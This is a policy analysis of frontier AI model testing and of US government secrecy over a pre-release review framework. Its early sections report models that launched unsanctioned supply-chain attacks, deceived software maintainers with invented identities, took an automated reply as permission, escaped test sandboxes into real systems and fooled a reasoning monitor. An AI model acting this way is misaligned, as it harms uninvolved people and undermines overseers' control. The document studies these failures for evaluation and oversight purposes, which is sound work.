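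The time a skilled team needs to break a model's safeguards is a useful measure because someone nearly always succeeds eventually. In December 2025 the British government said that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. But every system UK AISI had tested was still vulnerable, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Several hours of expert work would deter most casual misusers, but not a foreign intelligence service. Only whoever finds the method first has to do that work, and anyone they share it with can use it in minutes until the developer notices.

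Developers use two main kinds of automated test. In one, they give the model a fixed set of prompts that worked on earlier models. This makes the new model look good, since its developer may have trained it on similar attacks. To check whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program it had not used to produce training data. In the other, the attacker reads each reply and changes its approach. OpenAI gives the attacker a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

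That is a demanding standard, because small failure rates add up. In one of OpenAI's tests, attackers hid instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, a model at the older rate would have about a 2% chance of resisting all of 100 attacks, compared with about 81% at the newer rate. Over 1,000 attacks, the chance at the newer rate would fall to about 12%. Real attackers learn from each failure, so their attacks are not independent and the true odds could be worse.

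### Looking for rare behaviour

Testers can keep attacking a model's safeguards until something works, but to test its behaviour they have to wait for it to do something wrong on its own, which may be very rare.

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found six runs in which they had broken into real organisations' systems. At that rate, about one in 23,500, a test of 500 runs would have about a 2% chance of catching the behaviour, and testers would need around 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. The model may have had no opportunity to break into a real system in many of the 141,000 runs, so the rate was probably higher in runs where it could. The search also missed a seventh run, which Anthropic found in August. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

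Testers can't do that many runs for every behaviour that worries them, so they create situations in which a model is more likely to misbehave. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI did this. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The researchers tested whether a model would attempt one to complete a hacking exercise, without anyone suggesting it, even though it would harm people who had nothing to do with the exercise.

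A language model wrote 100 scenarios. In each, the tested model had to solve a difficult exercise against a named target. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Most scenarios began with a summary of the work so far, like those that long-running agents use when their records grow too long. The summary placed the model in the middle of a frustrating job, so no one had to run the first several hours of it.

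Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, then simulated the rest of the world, making up a realistic response to each command the tested model typed. No command reached a real network. If the tested model spotted a mistake in the simulation, the simulating model could go back and try again. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. Language models graded the records, and people checked the grading.

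### What GPT-6 Astra did in the simulations

UK AISI published its test results on 28 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, tested before its public release, carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, and used fake accounts to dispute security reviews that had correctly found a problem. The institute tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, so its rate is less certain. The other two rates are probably too low, because some runs ended while the model was still working towards an attack.

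Hacking scores would not have revealed this difference. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had both done well on UK AISI's corporate range, but only Sol carried out an attack in these simulations.

UK AISI found a similar pattern when it looked for cheating, which it defines as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes, but the more capable ones did not do so more often. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests. AISI thinks that training methods matter a great deal, not only ability. Anthropic's results support this. When the company simulated one of its own incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully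 about 30% of the time.

A model that cannot write a working attack cannot carry one out unasked, so a security agency could argue that an ability test identifies the models whose behaviour is worth worrying about. That was a good argument when most models failed the harder tests. Now that several can take over a simulated company network, an ability test puts all of them in the same group, and officials need another way to tell them apart.

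Astra's 29.2% does not predict its rate in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour and turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block it. Clearer instructions also made the behaviour much less common. In the ten scenarios where Astra had overstepped most often in early tests, it attacked outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. An operator could easily add that line, but an 8% failure rate after such a plain instruction is still high for an agent that works unsupervised.

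Astra also asked permission for a particular action at least once in 82% of the runs in those ten scenarios. The only possible reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of the runs, Astra treated this message as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. The two older models never asked permission. A model that asks is easier to control if someone can refuse, so a test with a human supervisor might have made Astra look better.

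### OpenAI's opposite result

OpenAI concluded that Astra was better behaved than Sol. In its own test of whether a model stays within its authorised target, Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, and its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

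Both sets of results may be accurate. Most coding tasks have a legitimate solution, but UK AISI's models had already tried the obvious approaches and failed. Astra might keep to its limits when it is making progress and look for ways around them when it is stuck. It might also do well on tests that resemble its training and badly on unfamiliar ones. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that finding no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

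Two competent teams ranked the same two models in opposite orders. Supporters of the civilian institutes should concede that this is a weakness in behaviour testing. An official choosing between the models would need to know which test was more like the job they had in mind.

Models may also act differently when they recognise a test. A model that holds back will look weaker in an ability test than it is, and one that behaves better than usual will seem too safe in a safeguard or behaviour test. A behaviour test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model may attack more freely if it concludes that no real person can get hurt. UK AISI thinks this may explain some of what Astra did.

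### Agents that reached real systems

The behaviour also occurred outside simulations. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed its own incidents. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

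The 19 unauthorised actions in UK AISI's own tests, also in July, came from ten of the 122 runs of a single exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's security team noticed odd network traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour, but the agents had not been monitored as they worked.

The test's design was partly to blame. OpenAI notes that UK AISI had not told the agents what they could use the internet for. In some runs, faulty instructions also made it seem that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But an agent also overstepped in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

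In the incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI, the testers were measuring hacking ability, and they could not have told from a score alone that anything was wrong. An agent that attacks a third party and never finds the flag gets a zero, the same as one that gives up without attacking anyone. But testers already have to read the records to catch cheating, so the NSA could learn a good deal about behaviour from its ability tests with little extra work.

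Anthropic admits that its safety evaluations before release did not predict misbehaviour as serious as these incidents either. It had never given its models a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs about whether the environment was real. It has since added one, but thinks other gaps probably remain. Similarly, Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour had appeared only once staff were using the model internally under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute concludes that testing before release is necessary, but that control should depend mainly on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use.

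Safeguards might have stopped much of this. Anthropic found that the hacking classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, but that another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. That model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Developers and testers often run models without their classifiers, so the public may be better protected from such behaviour than people affected by a test.

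### Asking a model is not enough

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of how it would behave, even though asking for one would take far fewer resources than running hundreds of simulations.

They went back to the most serious run in UK AISI's incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real project. They stopped the record just before the attempt, had the model's work summarised, and added statements to the summary indicating, for example, that the project's maintainer was real or that the model was on the real internet. With each edited summary, they let Mythos 5 continue the task in a simulation and separately asked it whether an attack would hurt anyone real and whether it was allowed.

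After the researchers added about four statements to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked every time, even with 16 statements. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

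The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap in three models. Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier Anthropic models, but they suspect this was partly because it detected that it was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it detected the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

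### Security agencies and behaviour

Defenders of the security agencies can reply that the agencies have also begun to address how models behave. CAISI and the NSA's AI centre worked together on the ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026, so the two traditions of testing now share a vocabulary.

The agencies' main term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term. In such an incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits an operator has set on their task, or that undermine human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so an agent that attacks a stranger's computer can cause a control incident even if nobody thought to forbid it, which fits what happened at UK AISI. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but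 created a foreseeable risk of one.

The National Law Review distinguishes a control incident, which is caused by an AI system, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system. An agent could also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making payments without permission or moving a machine in a way its operator has not authorised.

Several of the practices address problems from the summer. Companies should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a test's setup, allow connections only to approved addresses, and place decoys that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its permitted limits. After an incident, companies should have people verify the key facts and also check them with models from a different family. If an agent exceeds its limits during training, they should recover in a way that does not teach it to hide the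 behaviour next time.

According to The Vanguard USA, the practices are aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, the kind that government testers receive. If companies sent voluntary reports to both CAISI and the NSA, as the practices call for, the NSA would learn about behaviour in real work that no thirty-day test could reproduce. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI drew on its experience of testing frontier models securely, so it brought knowledge that the NSA may not have had.

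But these practices are mostly for containing an agent and cleaning up after it. They include no standard test of how often a model oversteps and no maximum acceptable rate. They also don't change the covered label. A company could follow all ten and still release a model that behaves as Astra did in UK AISI's simulations.

This gap in testing matters most for trusted partners, who may receive a covered model with fewer safeguards than the public version has. A bank would know from the label that the model hacks well, but it would have to ask the developer how often the model strays into other companies' systems.

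## What secrecy protects and what it costs

The bank could also ask the government what its testers saw, but section 3 does not oblige officials to answer. They withhold the test questions, the threshold for a covered model, the results for particular models, the rules of the review and the names of most participants. There are good reasons to withhold the questions, but most of them do not apply to the rules or the names.

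### The questions and the threshold

The main reason for classifying a benchmark is that adversaries who saw it could work out which exploits the US government can and can't detect (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). They could learn even more from a task copied from a real military network.

Secrecy leaves fewer people able to catch mistakes. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the token budget, but not the questions. A foreign hacker would learn very little from these figures. If the NSA had stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens, for example, a reader who knew this would have reason to doubt that a failure showed the limit of a model's ability, because no model has finished UK AISI's corporate range with fewer than 30 million.

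It is harder to decide whether the review threshold should be secret. A company that knew the exact score could train its model to fall just short of it, but without any information about the threshold, it couldn't plan. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review.

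The threshold would also be hard to keep secret if the labels became public. Suppose a model that solves 60% of UK AISI's expert puzzles doesn't get the label and one that solves 70% does. Rival developers would guess that the threshold falls between those scores, and each new model would narrow the range. The guess would be rough, because the classified tasks differ from AISI's puzzles.

### Results for a particular model

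Spies who see a model's high score before its release learn which company is worth stealing from. A detailed report could also describe a jailbreak that still works, or reveal how the developer built its filters. Results from a classified test can reveal the testing agency's secrets too. If the NSA announced that a model had found eight of the 20 unpublished flaws the agency held, it would disclose how many it had.

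Much of the case for secrecy weakens once the public has the model, because criminals can then test it themselves. Published results would help a hospital decide how fast to patch its software, since it probably can't run a cyber range. Londoño adds that when a model fails at work, published results help its user tell a fault in the model from a mistake in setting it up.

Publication also exposes errors and disagreements. Readers could spot the conflicting scores in the 2024 report on OpenAI's o1 only because the institutes released it. Because both UK AISI and OpenAI published their results, outsiders know that their tests ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. If either had kept its result private, the other's would have looked more settled than it is.

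The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars, analyse the data and share it with the public. The comparison is imperfect because AI test results, unlike crash data, could help someone plan an attack. But a score published without further detail doesn't show an attacker how to break into anything.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

The clearest change in American practice came in June 2026. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409 (carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). CAISI kept testing models internally.

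That explains when the halt began, but not what harm the reports were doing. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. Others were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order had given a new group work CAISI already did. Asked about the dispute, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

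Officials finished the framework by 1 August, yet in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had not resumed publishing its research. However, a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 carried the centre's name alongside UK AISI's, and the centre helped with the October advice on agents that exceed their instructions.

Little had been published before the halt, mainly the joint reports with the British on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 and the two DeepSeek evaluations. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited the DeepSeek evaluations in his letter of 26 June, arguing that they had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and that open findings help other researchers. If he is right, the halt worked against the administration's own aim of getting people to choose American AI. But he accepted that some findings would stay secret.

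The drawback of secrecy became clear on 12 June, three days after the Journal's report, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that its work had little influence on the decision. Because CAISI published nothing, the public knows of its favourable view of the safeguards only from Anthropic, which benefits from that view. A one-page summary could have shown whether the government's own testers supported the shutdown, without describing the jailbreak.

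On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent the administration nine questions in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They asked what standards and legal powers officials use to restrict a model, what part CAISI and the NSA play, and how a company can answer the evidence against it. They also asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a dangerous ability, which was the main point in dispute over Fable. The senators requested a reply within 30 days. The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking that month why CAISI's reports had stopped. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

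### British scores on the same models

UK AISI kept publishing while CAISI was silent. Its reports named Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and gave their results, but it kept most of its own test puzzles private. A government can therefore publish scores without publishing the questions. CAISI's silence also did not keep such information from foreign readers, who could get much of it from UK AISI's reports.

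Findings from the British institute also reach the public through developers. Transformer found that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the cards don't list. This is a weakness of relying on developers' documents, since developers have an interest in how the results look.

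Some evidence suggests that the British reports help defenders. The December results on UK AISI's hardest network led the National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Nobody appears to have measured how many did so, or whether it prevented an attack. OpenAI's and Anthropic's repairs to their safeguards are better documented, but those resulted from private reports to the companies.

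The reports contain a few hints that could help attackers, such as details about token budgets and the cost of an attempt, but a criminal with an ordinary account could discover these by experimenting. The description of how Astra deceived software developers is more specific, and a human attacker could copy it. The volunteers who maintain open-source software can also learn from it what to look out for, and they had no other way of knowing.

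No attack appears to have been publicly linked to one of these reports, but that is weak reassurance because attackers rarely disclose their sources. The British record also provides little evidence about the risk of publishing results from a classified benchmark, since those results might expose secrets that UK AISI's puzzles don't contain.

### The dispute over the framework

The White House has not publicly explained why it is withholding the August framework. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an Axios report in which an official told reporters that the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor asked why and got no reply. Semafor also reported that officials had told companies about plans to hold a public event to promote the framework.

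Semafor's *View*, a column, comes closest to defending the secrecy. It argues that the review's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do in attack and defence, knowledge it would want to keep private anyway. This is a reasonable argument for hiding what the testers find, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know how officials choose trusted partners. The columnist also suspects there isn't much of a safety test to hide yet.

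Officials haven't said so, but they may want secrecy because they expect to revise the rules often and each published version would invite lobbying. However, the companies most able to lobby have already previewed the text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

Criticism came from people with otherwise very different views. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the result would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Aya Ibrahim of the left-leaning AI Now Institute said that the public can't judge the quality of the benchmarks or see who is shaping the framework.

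On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish it. The letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), was signed by groups on the right, including Americans for Prosperity and R Street, and on the left, including Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. They accept that officials may need to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but they want the standards, requirements, structure and operating details made public, partly because Congress is writing its own rules and should know how the existing ones work.

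Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. Its practical argument concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and the independent testers METR and Redwood Research published detailed accounts that other developers could use to improve their defences. But the developers could not tell whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure, or whether its requirements conflict with the repairs they were making.

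Another example in the complaint is Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. Companies that report flaws rely on a 2015 law for protection from some lawsuits, and that protection was due to expire on 30 September. An administration official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress therefore had to decide whether to extend the protection without having seen the terms on which companies take part in Gold Eagle.

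The lawsuit has produced little information. In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 30 October the National Cyber Director's office withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

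The government withheld the framework under three exemptions in the Act, which cover classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged discussion within the government. The exemption for classified information is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, though part of the document may be classified, or officials may have classified it later. The exemption for privileged discussion fits poorly because officials went through the text with companies four days after its date, although the companies may have seen a different version. The government did not claim the Act's separate exemption for trade secrets for this document, so protecting companies' secrets does not seem to be the reason for withholding the rules themselves.

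### The names of those taking part

A developer may not want competitors to know that it has a model ready for testing. A trusted partner might become a target if thieves knew that it had a copy of the model or a login. Both concerns fade after the model's release.

In August, De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100, with no published criteria for choosing them. If one payment company uses a model for two months to fix its software while a competitor has no access, the competitor's customers face a greater risk without knowing it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes publishing the selection criteria. Officials could also publish the number of partners in each industry immediately, and their names a few months after the model's release.

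### What allies may see

Allies outside the process have also been waiting to see the rules, as Axios noted in August. The order gives the US government access before "other trusted partners", which Protect Democracy reads as up to thirty days of exclusive access. UK AISI would then have to wait for any covered model. The wording also allows a narrower reading, in which the passage applies only to partners who will use the model to repair their systems, and a foreign tester could work alongside the Americans. Since the scheme is voluntary, a company that shared a model early would at most break an agreement with the government.

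The White House acted on something like the stricter reading in September, when it asked companies to delay UK AISI's access to new models, but it had dropped this policy by 11 October. OpenAI later said that UK AISI's December results came from a pre-release version, so sharing does not seem to be banned outright. But Conner still listed the question as open two days after the reported reversal, and without a published rule, officials could return to the September policy without announcing it.

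Export controls can stop sharing altogether. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the directive of 12 June shut out cyber defenders from international partners along with every other foreign national. A British hospital may run the same software as an American one, but if only the American hospital's suppliers can use the model before its release, the British hospital's suppliers will start looking for flaws later.

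Sharing results is separate from sharing models. CAISI and UK AISI have a memorandum on joint research and testing, but a classified NSA score could go only to British officials with the right clearance, who couldn't publish it. UK AISI would therefore have to repeat the work on unclassified tests to tell the public anything. Publishing more would make American secrecy less effective, which gives some officials in Washington a reason to want control over what UK AISI receives. The reported September request, though, was about who tested first, not about publication.

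The five senators fear that uncertainty will push allies towards Chinese models, but their evidence is thin. They note that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown, though share prices move for many reasons. They also note that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in. It did so because American models refused to help, and those refusals had nothing to do with secret rules.

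### Publishing part of it

Export controls offer a model for the threshold. De Mooy explains that the government has for decades published figures such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, so that companies know when the rules apply, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. For AI, officials could publish a simple screen and keep the deciding test secret. For example, they might say that any model able to finish a named public cyber range even once in ten attempts should be assessed. The screen would catch some models that turn out not to qualify, but that matters little if the only consequence is a conversation with the government.

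Computing power is the easiest screen to use because developers know it before training starts. One earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. But a company can stay below a threshold and then add dangerous abilities with further training that needs little computing power. De Mooy would therefore use any threshold only to decide which models to examine, alongside tests of what they can do.

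Officials could publish a summary of each review and put the sensitive evidence in a classified annex. The senators asked for their answers in this form, and Trump used it for his national-security memorandum in June. Officials might state in the summary that a model could take over a small undefended network and that its safeguards held for six hours, and describe the method in the annex. Whoever writes the summary would still decide what to leave out, so someone else needs to compare it with the annex.

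Outside reviewers with security clearances could check the NSA's grading, and the senators asked whether such experts would have any part in the benchmark. The reviewers could check a random sample of records instead of repeating every test. If the graders had marked 5% of attempts wrongly, a reviewer who checked 50 randomly chosen records would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake. The reviewers could then tell the public how many records they checked and how many were wrong. The public would still have to trust them, and the government would still decide who got a clearance.

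Delaying publication is sometimes enough protection. OpenAI described the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent after fixing them, when describing them was much less dangerous. Officials could set a date for publishing each result, perhaps 90 days after release, and allow an extension if a flaw was still unfixed. This wouldn't work for everything, since some flaws in old equipment go unfixed for years.

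Annual totals would reveal less. De Mooy proposes publishing how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how each one ended, with prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. If the government reported that two of seven reviews ran past the thirty-day limit, Congress would know the limit wasn't working. With so few companies at the frontier, journalists could probably guess which models had run late. The totals also wouldn't show whether any of the seven decisions was right.

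Members of Congress can read secret evidence that the public can't. However, Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Private briefings would help with oversight, but members couldn't freely tell voters about a bad decision they learned of there.

De Mooy also wants consequences if officials fail to report. An inspector general or Congress would be told of the first failure, and after repeated failures the programme would end unless Congress renewed it. Trump could require reports by amending his order, but he or a later president could cancel that requirement just as easily, so a lasting requirement would need a law.
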